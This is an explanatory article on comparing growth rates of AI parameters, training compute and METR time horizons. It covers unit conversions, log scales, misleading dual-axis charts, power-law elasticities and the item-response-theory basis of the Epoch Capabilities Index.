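# Comparing growth in AI parameters, training compute and task length on one scale, and when matching slopes mislead

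## The three measures and the claim that they grow alike

Three of the most familiar measures of progress in artificial intelligence (AI) are parameter count, training compute and time horizon. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train it. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50%, where length is measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Researchers have described all three as growing exponentially, and the growth rates have sometimes looked alike.

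*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) plots OpenAI's research and development compute and the time horizon of its models from 2018 to 2025. On a logarithmic axis, both series form roughly straight lines, which a footnote describes as having "nearly the same slope". The paper adds that its theory does not require this. Compute is measured in computer operations and time horizon in minutes of human work. The two have no obvious reason to grow at the same rate, so a reader may well suspect that more compute produces a proportional increase in time horizon. Whether that is right depends on what drives each trend.

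### Exponential growth and logarithmic axes

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in every equal period. Suppose A starts at 1, B starts at 1,000, and both double every year.

| Year | A | log₁₀ A | B | log₁₀ B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.00 | 1,000 | 3.00 |
| 1 | 2 | 0.30 | 2,000 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 4 | 0.60 | 4,000 | 3.60 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.90 | 8,000 | 3.90 |

On an ordinary axis, B rises steeply while A looks almost flat. A logarithmic axis gives equal space to equal multiples, so the step from 1 to 10 takes as much room as the step from 10 to 100. On this axis, A and B are parallel straight lines, each rising by 0.30 a year. If y = y₀ · gᵗ, then log y = log y₀ + t · log g, so the starting value y₀ sets the height of the line and the yearly growth factor g alone sets its slope.

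On a log scale, the choice of units changes a line's height but not its slope, so growth in operations can be compared with growth in minutes. For the same reason, parallel lines show equal growth rates but don't show how the levels compare. A chart with two vertical axes can mislead, because the slopes are comparable only if a tenfold rise takes up the same length on both axes.

### Parameters

Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) compares parameters to knobs that can be adjusted to improve how a model processes information. GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes of disk space.

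Parameter count is in principle the easiest of the three measures to get right, because it is a whole number that the developer knows exactly. Outsiders can count the parameters when a developer releases the model itself, but several leading companies don't disclose the size of their best systems. OpenAI, for example, published the figure for GPT-3 but withheld it for GPT-4. A chart of parameters therefore either relies on outside estimates or has fewer data points at the frontier, where the recent trend matters most.

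The measured growth rate can also depend on which parameters are counted. A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parameters, the active ones, to process each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 600 billion parameters might use 40 billion per token, a fifteenth of the total. If that ratio stayed constant over the years, both counts would grow at the same rate. But if developers make their models sparser, so that a smaller share of the parameters is active, the total count grows faster than the active count, and charts of the two will have different slopes for the same models.

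### Training compute

The unit of compute is the FLOP, a single floating-point operation such as an addition or multiplication. Developers seldom publish the total used in training, so researchers have to estimate it. They can calculate it from the size of the model and the amount of training data, or multiply the number of chips by their speed, the running time and the share of their capacity in use. The first method uses the parameter count as an input, so the compute estimate depends directly on it.

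Much of the published work on compute trends uses the database of Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the resources behind AI. Epoch AI counts a model as "notable" if it appeared in a paper with more than 1,000 citations, set a record on a recognised benchmark, has historical importance or runs in a widely used product. Its frontier series includes only the models that ranked among the ten largest by compute when they were released. In its analysis of data up to May 2024, Epoch AI estimated the compute at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 and 5 × 10²⁵ for Google's Gemini Ultra. By Our World in Data's calculation, one high-end graphics card would have to run non-stop for about 45,000 years to match the Gemini Ultra figure.

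These figures are estimates, and Epoch AI acknowledges that its database is missing many models and that it could not estimate compute for others. The growth rate also depends on which models are included. Two game-playing systems from Google DeepMind, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, used so much compute for their time that excluding them raises the estimate of recent frontier growth from 3.3-fold to 4.2-fold a year.

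The OpenAI line in the chart by Whitfill and colleagues shows R&D compute, which is training compute plus the compute a developer uses for experiments. They estimated it by converting OpenAI's spending in dollars, taken from tax filings and Epoch AI, into FLOP. The conversion depends on which chips the company used, what they cost and how fully it used them. Whitfill and colleagues concede that this "involves guesswork", though they expect the result to be roughly right. The similarity they noticed is therefore between time horizon and an estimate of R&D compute based on spending. It applies to training compute only if the two kinds of compute grew at the same rate, which would need to be checked.

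### Time horizon

The third measure, task length, needs the most explanation because it does not count anything inside a machine. It comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems. AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, explains why METR developed it. An ordinary benchmark is a set of test tasks of roughly similar difficulty. Models fail most of them at first and pass nearly all within a few years, after which the benchmark can no longer measure improvement. To follow progress from 2019 onward, METR wanted a single vertical axis that could show both very weak and very strong models.

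In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) based that axis on how long tasks take people. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and picking out which of four files is a shell script takes three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script that converts data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. Among the longest is speeding up a trading program with custom code for graphics chips, which takes eight hours.

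Next, the researchers paid skilled professionals, with about five years of experience on average, to attempt the tasks and timed them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful completion times, which is equivalent to averaging on a logarithmic scale. If one person takes an hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half, so one slow worker affects the result less. For 21 tasks, the researchers used their own estimates instead.

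The AI models then attempted the same tasks, about eight times each, and every attempt counted as a success or a failure. For each model Kwa and colleagues fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that turns task length into a probability of success:

p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, β is the steepness of the curve, and σ is the function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), which equals one half when x is zero. The probability is therefore 50% when t = h, so h is the model's 50% time horizon. For a hypothetical model with a horizon of 60 minutes and a steepness of 0.6 (using base-2 logarithms), the formula predicts success on 80% of attempts at 12-minute tasks, about 65% at 30-minute tasks, 35% at two-hour tasks and 20% at five-hour tasks. Real models are similar, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than their 50% horizons.

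In the last step, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line to the points. The horizons ranged from two seconds for GPT-2, released in 2019, to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, released in 2025, which is more than 3,000 times as long. The line corresponds to a doubling roughly every seven months.

The name "time horizon" misleads many people. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person about two hours, not to how long the model works. On tasks it completes, the model is typically several times faster than a person. Its chance of success also varies among tasks of similar length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon a little over two hours, always succeeded at about a third of tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed at another third,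 and had mixed results on the rest. Horizons also depend on the kind of work. METR found them 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve operating a computer by sight, according to a later METR post by one of the original paper's main authors. Finally, the same proportional increase in horizon can be harder at some lengths than at others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, finds the tenfold jump from 3 to 30 minutes much easier than the one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

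Task-length data are weakest for the longest tasks, which are scarce and expensive to time. METR (2026) enlarged its suite to 228 tasks, of which 31 take eight hours or more, but it had measured human times for only five of the 31. Strong models pass so many of the tasks that the upper end of the curve is poorly constrained. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) points out that the estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66. By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable with that suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, presents METR's next round of evaluations. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), that round adds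 tasks estimated to take people far longer.

Researchers can trust the trend despite these wide intervals because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If METR had chosen easier tasks, for example, all the models would have scored higher together, which is why Kwa and colleagues have more confidence in the slope than in any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis.

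Errors that grow with task length change the slope. This would happen if METR recruited stronger professionals for the harder tasks, or if its estimates for long tasks are too high. ErnestScribbler could not test for the first problem with the data available. A wrong estimate of how fully OpenAI used its chips would likewise distort the compute slope considerably if the error varied from year to year, but not if it stayed constant.

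### Two inputs and an output

Parameters and training compute are inputs that a developer pays for and chooses when planning a training run. Time horizon is an output that the developer can't set in advance and has to measure after training the model.

A match between the growth rates of two inputs is therefore not very surprising. Our World in Data describes data, parameters and compute as typically having to grow together, because larger datasets typically need more parameters, and more of either needs more operations. If parameters and compute rise at related rates, that mostly reflects how engineers build models.

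A match between an input and an output would be more informative, because no such arithmetic links a minute of a programmer's work to an operation on a chip. If the relation held up, we could predict future abilities from present budgets, and Whitfill and colleagues do project time horizons from OpenAI's own spending plans. But better algorithms, data and tools around the model can also affect the output, and the input and output can grow at different rates. In November 2026 METR reported that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been rising about 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025, and it was confident that faster scaling of training compute was not the cause, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*.

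### Closeness, connection and law

People who point to two similar lines on a chart may be making any of three claims, and the claims need different evidence.

The most modest claim is closeness, which means that the slopes estimated for two measures are numerically similar for particular models over particular years. Readers can check this with the data behind the chart once they decide how close the slopes must be. The slopes may be close in one period but not in the next.

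Two series are connected if one drives the other or if a common cause, such as the money flowing into AI, drives both. Connected series can have quite different slopes. If every tenfold rise in compute brought a threefold rise in time horizon, the two would be tightly linked, but the horizon line would be only about half as steep. Series with no connection can also have close slopes by chance, as when a young company's customer list happens to grow as fast as OpenAI's compute. Departures from trend are better evidence. If the horizon also lags when compute grows unusually slowly for a while, a connection is more likely.

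A law goes further and specifies how much the horizon would change if someone changed the compute, even in conditions nobody has yet observed. The word can be confusing because technologists also use it for plain regularities. Gordon Moore, a cofounder of Intel, saw that the density of components on a chip was doubling roughly every year and predicted that it would continue to do so. People came to call this Moore's Law, and The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* groups METR's chart with it. But Moore's Law relates density only to time, so it can't be used to predict what would happen if chipmakers halved their research budgets.

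Whitfill and colleagues argue that if the growth rate of compute halves, the growth rate of time horizon will halve too. They derive this from a model of how compute contributes to better algorithms, together with the observation that both series have grown at steady rates. The derivation doesn't depend on the slopes being nearly equal, and it would also work if the horizon line were half as steep as the compute line.

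## Putting growth rates in the same unit

Two slopes have to be in the same unit before a reader can compare them, and the organisations that publish them use different ones. METR gives the growth of time horizons as a doubling time in days. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard last updated on 5 November 2026, leads with the factor by which compute grows each year. A reader has to convert one of the figures to see that METR's doubling time of 130.8 days for models since 2023 is faster growth than Epoch AI's 5 times a year for frontier training compute.

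### Three ways to state one rate

An exponential trend has a single growth rate, which people state in three ways. The doubling time, T, is how long the quantity takes to double. The yearly factor, g, is the number it multiplies by in a year. The slope, s, is the yearly rise in its base-10 logarithm, in orders of magnitude (OOM) per year, so tenfold growth a year is 1 OOM per year. With T in years:

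s = log₁₀ g

T = 0.301 / s

g = 2^(1/T)

The 0.301 is log₁₀ 2, the fraction of an OOM in one doubling. Frontier training compute grows by a factor of 5 each year, so the first formula gives log₁₀ 5, or 0.70 OOM per year. The second gives a doubling time of 0.301 / 0.70 = 0.43 years, or 5.2 months. The third recovers the annual growth factor, since a year contains 12 / 5.2, or 2.3, doublings, and 2^2.3 is about 5.

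Dividing 3.61 by a doubling time in months, or 110 by a doubling time in days, gives the slope in OOM per year. METR's doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019 therefore equals 110 / 196.5 = 0.56 OOM per year, or growth by a factor of 3.6 each year.

Growth is also often stated in doublings per year or as an annual percentage, and both can cause mistakes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) puts the progress of Tesla's self-driving system at about 0.6 doublings a year. Multiplying by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2, gives 0.18 OOM per year, or a doubling every 20 months. Epoch AI reports that the performance a dollar buys in AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. That is a yearly factor of 1.49, not 0.49, so the slope is log10(1.49), or 0.17 OOM per year. The two slopes are almost identical, but that doesn't show that chip prices set the pace of self-driving cars.

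Each end of an interval also needs to be converted separately. METR's interval around its 130.8-day doubling time runs from 107 to 161 days. A shorter doubling time means faster growth, so 161 days gives the lower slope, 0.68 OOM per year, and 107 days gives the upper one, 1.03.

The choice of unit affects how large a difference looks. When METR enlarged its task suite in January 2026, its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165.3 to 130.8 days. This same change makes the doubling time 21% shorter, the slope 26% steeper and the yearly growth factor 50% larger (6.9 instead of 4.6). Slope is the best unit for comparisons because a line with twice the slope covers twice as many orders of magnitude in the same time.

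When quantities multiply, their slopes also add. The compute in a training run is the money spent on it times the computing power each dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that training costs grow 3.5 times a year, or 0.54 OOM, and that performance per dollar grows by 0.17 OOM a year. The sum is about 0.7 OOM per year, which agrees with the figure for frontier training compute. This is only a rough check, because the performance-per-dollar figure starts in 2023 and averages over all AI chips sold, while the compute figure starts in 2020.

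### The rates side by side

The table below converts the latest published rates. The parameter figure is a historical rate from Our World in Data, calculated from data that end in late 2024. The time-horizon figures are METR's, and the rest are Epoch AI's. The published intervals are in brackets, converted where necessary.

| Measure | Period | Published | Doubling time | Factor per year | OOM per year |
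|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, notable models | since 2010 | Jan 2025 | 12 months | 2 | 0.30 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | since 2024 | Oct 2026 | 9 months | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| Developers' compute spending (training costs only) | – | Nov 2026 | 6.6 months | 3.5 | 0.54 |
| Training compute, frontier language models | since 2020 | Nov 2026 | 5.2 months (4.6–6.0) | 5 (4–6) | 0.70 (0.60–0.78) |
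| 50% time horizon | since 2019 | Jan 2026 | 196.5 days | 3.6 | 0.56 |
| 50% time horizon | since 2023 | Jan 2026 | 130.8 days (107–161) | 6.9 (4.8–11) | 0.84 (0.68–1.03) |
| 50% time horizon | since 2024 | Jan 2026 | 88.6 days | 17 | 1.24 |

A row without an interval is no more certain than the others. METR gives none for its 2019 fit, but the almost identical fit to its older task suite had an interval of 162 to 223 days, or 0.49 to 0.68 OOM per year. The intervals also mean different things. Epoch AI calls its training compute interval a 90% interval. METR produces its intervals by repeatedly resampling tasks and runs at random, so they mainly show how much the estimate might change with different tasks. A statistical test is needed to establish that two slopes are equal, even if their intervals overlap.

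Rounding hides some uncertainty as well. If a source rounds to the nearest month and reports a doubling every six months, the true slope could be anywhere from 0.56 to 0.66. METR, by contrast, reports doubling times to a tenth of a day, which is more precise than the width of its intervals justifies. Its figures also predate March 2026, when METR fixed a mistake in its statistical method that had affected its measurements, so a new fit could give somewhat different doubling times.

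The table has no row for the Epoch Capabilities Index, a well-known measure that combines many benchmarks into one score. The index rises by points per year rather than by a factor, so it has no doubling time.

### The choices behind the rows

The first and fourth rows cover different groups of models, so they don't establish that training compute grows more than twice as fast as parameters. The parameter row covers notable models of all sizes since 2010, while the compute row covers only the five largest language models at any time since 2020. According to Our World in Data, compute for the broader group since 2010 doubled about every six months, or 0.60 OOM per year, and parameters grew about half as fast. Restricting a series to language models can make its slope considerably steeper. Training datasets across all models doubled every nine to ten months, a slope of 0.36 to 0.40, while those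 of language models tripled each year, a slope of 0.48.

Training compute is counted per model, whereas chip sales cover the whole world and every use, including experiments and answering users' requests. The largest training runs can grow faster than chip sales because, as Epoch AI explains, developers have been using more chips at once and training for longer. If both rates held, the largest run would double every year relative to the chips sold in a quarter. That can't go on indefinitely, since a run can't use more chips than exist. The spending row covers only training costs, which leave out the compute that developers use for experiments and for serving customers, so total compute spending could grow faster or more slowly.

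Growth in chip sales also depends on whether one counts chips or computing power. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPU AI chips in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but the total computing power shipped doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. The table uses computing power.

It also uses the amount sold each quarter rather than the total in use, which can grow at a different rate. Suppose a company sells 1 unit of computing power in its first year, and sales then grow by a factor of 2.5 each year, to 2.5, 6.25 and 15.6 units. The running total grows by a factor of 3.5 in the second year, 2.8 in the third and 2.6 in the fourth, gradually approaching 2.5. When sales growth changes, the total's growth rate takes time to follow.

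The starting date can matter more than any of this. *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), a summary of Epoch AI's findings from January, gives growth of 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1. The newer figure of 2.5 starts in 2024, so it leaves out 2023, when quarterly additions grew roughly sixfold after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since then, but Epoch AI finds the evidence statistically insignificant and suggests that it may only reflect a lull between chip generations. The contrast is greater over a longer span. Our World in Data reports that training compute doubled every two years between 1950 and 2010, a slope of 0.15, which is a quarter of the slope since.

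Moving the start of the time-horizon series from 2019 to 2024 more than doubles the slope. An early version of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) reported that growth since 2023, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of growth since 2019. But by January 2026, METR's slope since 2023 was 50% steeper than its slope since 2019. The three horizon rows are not independent, because every model released since 2024 is also in the two longer series. The shorter fits use few models, as METR re-estimated only 14 with the new suite.

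Growth measured over a very short period can convert to an absurd yearly rate. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the value of OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents had recently been doubling about every month. That converts to growth by a factor of 4,096 a year, or 3.6 OOM. The conversion is correct, but it describes the pace over a few months and doesn't predict growth over a full year.

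The choice of task suite also affects the measured growth rate. When METR changed its suite, the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, and those of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 rose by 55% and 11%. Lowering the early points and raising the late ones makes the trend line steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, so the two suites measure slightly different trends. The fit since 2019 combines results from both suites, because METR kept its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of rerunning the models.

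Finally, each point needs a date, and two series should use the same kind. METR plots a model at its release, not on the day it publishes the measurement, which can come much later. Other researchers may prefer the date of the paper describing the model, or the end of training. Switching from one kind of date to another moves the line sideways, and it also changes the slope if the gap between the dates grows or shrinks over time. Suppose compute rises by 4 OOM over six years when dated by the end of training, a slope of 0.67 OOM per year. If developers shorten the wait before release from nine months to three over that time, the release dates span only five and a half years, and the slope becomes 0.73.

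### Indexing to a base date

The series themselves can be drawn on one axis if they are indexed, which means dividing every value in a series by its value at a chosen base date. Each series then equals 1 at that date and has no unit, so FLOP and minutes can share a scale. On a logarithmic axis, indexing moves each line up or down without changing its slope, as any change of units does, and all the lines meet at the base date. For example, METR's 80% horizons follow a similar trend to its 50% horizons, so the two would nearly coincide after indexing.

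The next table indexes three idealised series to 2020. One grows by a factor of 5 a year, the rate for frontier training compute, another by 3.6, the rate for time horizon since 2019, and the third by 2, the rate for parameters.

| Year | 5 times a year | 3.6 times a year | 2 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 25 | 13 | 4 |
| 2024 | 625 | 168 | 16 |
| 2026 | 15,625 | 2,177 | 64 |
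| OOM gained by 2026 | 4.19 | 3.34 | 1.81 |

By 2026 the first series is seven times as high as the second, a difference that is obvious on an ordinary axis. But on a logarithmic chart with one centimetre per year and one per OOM, the first line rises 4.2 centimetres and the second 3.3, at angles of 35 and 29 degrees. Most people would call those slopes similar. The third line, at 17 degrees, is clearly less steep.

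The first two are even harder to separate in real data, because the points scatter around the line. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.5 alone runs from 170 to 729 minutes, or 0.63 OOM. After six years of growing at different rates, the two lines are 0.86 OOM apart.

The base date changes how the chart looks. With 2020 as the base, the lines spread apart and compute seems to pull ahead. With 2026 as the base, the lines converge, so the time horizon starts above compute and seems to lose its lead. Which line is higher has no meaning in either chart, because operations can't be converted into minutes.

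A poorly measured base value does more harm, because every later value is divided by it. When METR changed its task suite, its estimate of the time horizon for GPT-4's November 2023 version fell from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, while its estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 289 to 320 minutes. Opus 4.5's horizon therefore went from 34 times that of GPT-4 to 89 times. It went only from 5.2 to 5.3 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose estimate hardly changed. Dividing by the fitted line's value at the base date is safer, because the line draws on all the points.

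### How two axes can make any two exponentials coincide

Many charts skip indexing and give each series its own axis, with FLOP on the left, say, and minutes on the right. Even if both axes are logarithmic, the designer can then make any two growing exponentials coincide. How steep a line looks depends on its slope and on how much room the axis gives an OOM:

steepness on the page = slope × (height of the axis / OOM that the axis spans)

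If training compute grows 0.70 OOM per year and parameters grow 0.30, a chart with two vertical axes can still show them with the same slope. On a chart ten centimetres tall, a left axis from 1 to 100,000 spans five OOM at two centimetres each, so compute climbs 1.4 centimetres a year. For parameters to climb as fast, each OOM on the right axis must take up 4.6 centimetres, so that axis spans 2.15 OOM, from 1 to about 140. If both series start at 1 in 2020, the lines lie on top of each other, although by 2026 compute has grown 244 times as much as parameters.

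This always works because setting the bottom and top of an axis determines both the height and the steepness of a straight line. It can also happen unintentionally. If charting software runs each axis from the smallest to the largest value of its own series, every steady exponential goes from the bottom left corner to the top right. The choice of axes can also make two series with equal growth rates look different. But it can't straighten a bent line, so if both lines steepen in the same year, the axes are not the cause.

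The remedy is to plot all the series on one axis marked in orders of magnitude (OOM) since the base date, with every OOM the same length. That axis can still be labeled in both FLOP and minutes. Readers can check whether a published two-axis chart uses the same scale on both sides by measuring the distance from one power of ten to the next on each.

The chart should also show each slope and its interval beside the line, for example "training compute since 2020: 0.70 OOM per year (0.60–0.78)" and "time horizon since 2023: 0.84 (0.68–1.03)". Slopes are hard to judge by eye even when the lines share one axis, because a wider chart flattens every line. If each year spans three centimetres instead of one, the lines for growth of 5 and 3.6 times a year rise at 13 and 10.5 degrees, and the gap between them shrinks from six degrees to less than three.

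## Translating one measure into another

Orders of magnitude per year make growth rates comparable, but converting a given amount of compute into minutes of time horizon requires a formula that relates their levels. A power law links compute to horizon directly. The alternative is to convert compute into a score on a latent scale, an ability score that a statistical model infers from many test results, and then convert that score into minutes.

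### Power laws and elasticity

A power law between horizon H and compute C has the form

H = k · C^γ

The exponent γ is the elasticity, which is roughly the percentage change in H that goes with a 1% change in C. If γ is 1, the two are proportional, so twice the compute goes with twice the horizon. If γ is 0.5, the horizon doubles only when compute quadruples. Taking logarithms gives log H = log k + γ · log C, which is a straight line with slope γ on a chart with logarithmic axes. Elasticity has no unit. The constant k converts between FLOP and minutes, so its value changes if we measure the horizon in hours instead.

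Such laws are easy to come by. Let compute and horizon grow exponentially with slopes s_C and s_H, in OOM per year:

C = C₀ · 10^(s_C · t)

H = H₀ · 10^(s_H · t)

The compute equation gives t = log₁₀(C/C₀) / s_C. Putting that into the horizon equation removes time altogether:

H = H₀ · (C/C₀)^(s_H / s_C)

This is a power law with γ = s_H / s_C and k = H₀ / C₀^γ. Equal slopes give γ = 1. The derivation does not require compute to affect the horizon, or the two to share a cause, so any two quantities that grow exponentially over the same years satisfy a power law.

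A savings account that pays 5% interest, for example, grows by 0.021 OOM per year. METR's time horizon has grown by 0.56 OOM per year since 2019, so it follows a power law in the account balance with an elasticity of about 26. Each 1% increase in the balance goes with a 30% longer horizon. The fit would be excellent, even though paying more interest would not improve AI.

The same algebra gives more believable numbers when applied to compute, but they vary widely. The table below lists METR's three horizon slopes divided by the 0.70 OOM per year growth in frontier training compute. It also gives the horizon each resulting law implies for a model trained with ten times the compute of GPT-4, which has a horizon of about 4 minutes and, by Epoch AI's estimate, used 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

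| Horizon series | Slope (OOM per year) | Elasticity γ | Implied horizon at 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| since 2019 | 0.56 | 0.80 | 25 minutes |
| since 2023 | 0.84 | 1.20 | 63 minutes |
| since 2024 | 1.24 | 1.77 | 3.9 hours |

The answers differ by a factor of nine, though all three rows use the same compute trend and starting model. Each elasticity also includes the effect of everything else that improved over its period, so using a row to translate compute into minutes assumes that those improvements will continue at the same pace relative to compute. A developer who trained a model with ten times GPT-4's compute but only 2023 methods would have no reason to expect any of these horizons.

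### Item response theory

The latent-scale route starts from an old problem in education: how to compare students who sat different exams. The standard solution is item response theory (IRT), which gives every test-taker an ability and every question, or item, a difficulty. In the simplest version, as *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) sets it out for language models, the probability that model i answers item j correctly is

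P = σ(θᵢ − bⱼ)

where θ is ability, b is difficulty and σ is the S-shaped function from METR's success curve. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50% chance. One unit more ability raises the chance to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%.

Researchers often add parameters for each item. Discrimination, a, multiplies the difference θ − b, so that P = σ(a(θ − b)). An item with high discrimination sharply separates slightly weaker models from slightly stronger ones. A guessing parameter, c, sets the minimum probability of a correct answer, such as 0.25 for guessing at random on a four-option question. The formula then becomes P = c + (1 − c) · σ(a(θ − b)).

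Abilities and difficulties can't be observed directly, so a computer estimates both at once by searching for the values that best reproduce the record of right and wrong answers. A model gets a high ability estimate if it passes items that most models fail, and an item gets a high difficulty estimate if only high-ability models pass it.

METR's curve, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), has the same form, with the logarithm of the horizon as the ability and the logarithm of human time as the difficulty. Fithian therefore treats METR's method as an application of IRT. However, METR bases each task's difficulty on human completion times instead of inferring it from the models' results, so its ability scores are in minutes.

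### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). They model the score of model m on benchmark b as

score = σ(α_b · (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability (not compute), and D_b and α_b are the benchmark's difficulty and slope. Epoch AI compares capability to a chess player's Elo rating, since chess puzzles can have Elo ratings too.

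The method can compare models that never took the same test, as long as other models link them. Take two benchmarks, Easy and Hard, both with a slope of 1, and set the difficulty of Easy at 0. Model X scores 50% on Easy, so its capability is 0. Model Y scores 88% on Easy, so its capability is 2. Y also scores 27% on Hard, so the difficulty of Hard is one unit above Y's capability, at 3. Model Z has taken only Hard and scores 73%, so its capability is 4. This places Z four units above X, but the comparison depends entirely on Y's scores. If Y had trained on the questions in Easy, its estimated capability would be too high, and so would the estimated difficulty of Hard and capability of Z.

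Real data require many such links because the slopes are also unknown. Ho and colleagues had 179 models and 38 benchmarks but only 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs, and they dropped models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The current index uses 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. It includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because a score near either extreme is compatible with a wide range of capabilities.

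A gain of ten percentage points reflects different increases in capability on benchmarks with different slopes. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives an example of two benchmarks with the same difficulty. A model needs about 35 more ECI points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but only about 13 more on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21.

Unlike textbook IRT, the method uses each benchmark's average score instead of results on individual questions, which developers often don't publish. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would roughly double its weight. The method also assumes that one number can describe a model, but on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than its capability predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. METR's tasks are mostly software work, so a model that is unusually good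 at coding may well have a longer horizon than its ECI suggests.

### Why the zero and the unit are conventions

The score formula depends only on the product α_b · (C_m − D_b). Adding 100 to every capability and difficulty leaves this product unchanged, and so does multiplying them all by ten while dividing every slope by ten. The predicted scores stay the same in both cases, so benchmark data can't determine where zero lies or how large a unit should be. Whoever builds the scale has to choose both, as Anders Celsius did when he picked two fixed points for his thermometer.

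Ho and colleagues set their scale by giving the WinoGrande benchmark a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI sets the scale of the published index by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The two models have capabilities of 1.81 and 2.65 on the paper's scale, so one unit on that scale is worth about 24 ECI points. The frontier growth of 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues report is therefore about 13 ECI points a year.

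Neither number is meaningful by itself. Epoch AI calls absolute slopes on the index meaningless but treats a change in slope as a sign that progress has sped up or slowed down. No choice of anchors can settle the harder question of whether equal steps on the scale are equal gains in ability.

Anchoring an index to the wrong model can stretch its whole scale, as a mistake at Anthropic shows. The company publishes its own version of the index, which adds results from internal benchmarks. According to *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, a post by a statistical consultant, the first edition assigned 130 to the October 2024 release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of the original June release. Epoch AI puts the October release at 134.3. If GPT-5 stayed at 150, a gap of 15.7 points would become 20, and every other gap would also grow by 27%. Progress would appear 27% faster, but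 each doubling of the time horizon would also take 27% more points.

### From capability scores to minutes

To give their scale a meaning, Ho and colleagues matched it to METR's horizons. They took the models with both kinds of score, chose about 60% of them at random and fitted a straight line from capability to the logarithm of the horizon. The resulting formula gives the horizon in minutes:

H = exp(3.69 · C_m − 4.58)

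With the capability values in their paper, this gives a horizon of 3.8 minutes for the original GPT-4 and about three hours for GPT-5. METR's figures at the time were about four minutes or somewhat more for GPT-4 and a little over two hours for GPT-5. The horizon doubles with each 0.19-unit rise in capability (ln 2 / 3.69).

When Epoch AI launched ECI, it offered a simpler rule, that a gain of 5 points went with roughly one doubling of METR's horizon. At 24 points per unit, 0.19 units is about 4.5 points, so this is nearly the same conversion in different units. Both conversions come from the same organisation and largely the same data, so their agreement isn't independent support.

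Ho and colleagues tested their formula on the remaining 40% of models and report an R² of 0.85. R² measures how much better the formula predicts than guessing the average would, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no improvement. At an R² of 0.85, the typical error is about 39% of the data's standard deviation. If the horizons had a standard deviation of one OOM, the formula would typically be wrong by a factor of about 2.4.

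In the same paper, scores on GPQA Diamond, which consists of difficult science questions, predicted the horizon with an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath, which consists of advanced mathematics problems, reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both results, and Ho and colleagues caution that a high R² is easy to get with so few. The median R² for the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. SWE-bench Verified scores predicted the horizon less well than simply guessing the average horizon, even though the benchmark tests software work, as METR's tasks do.

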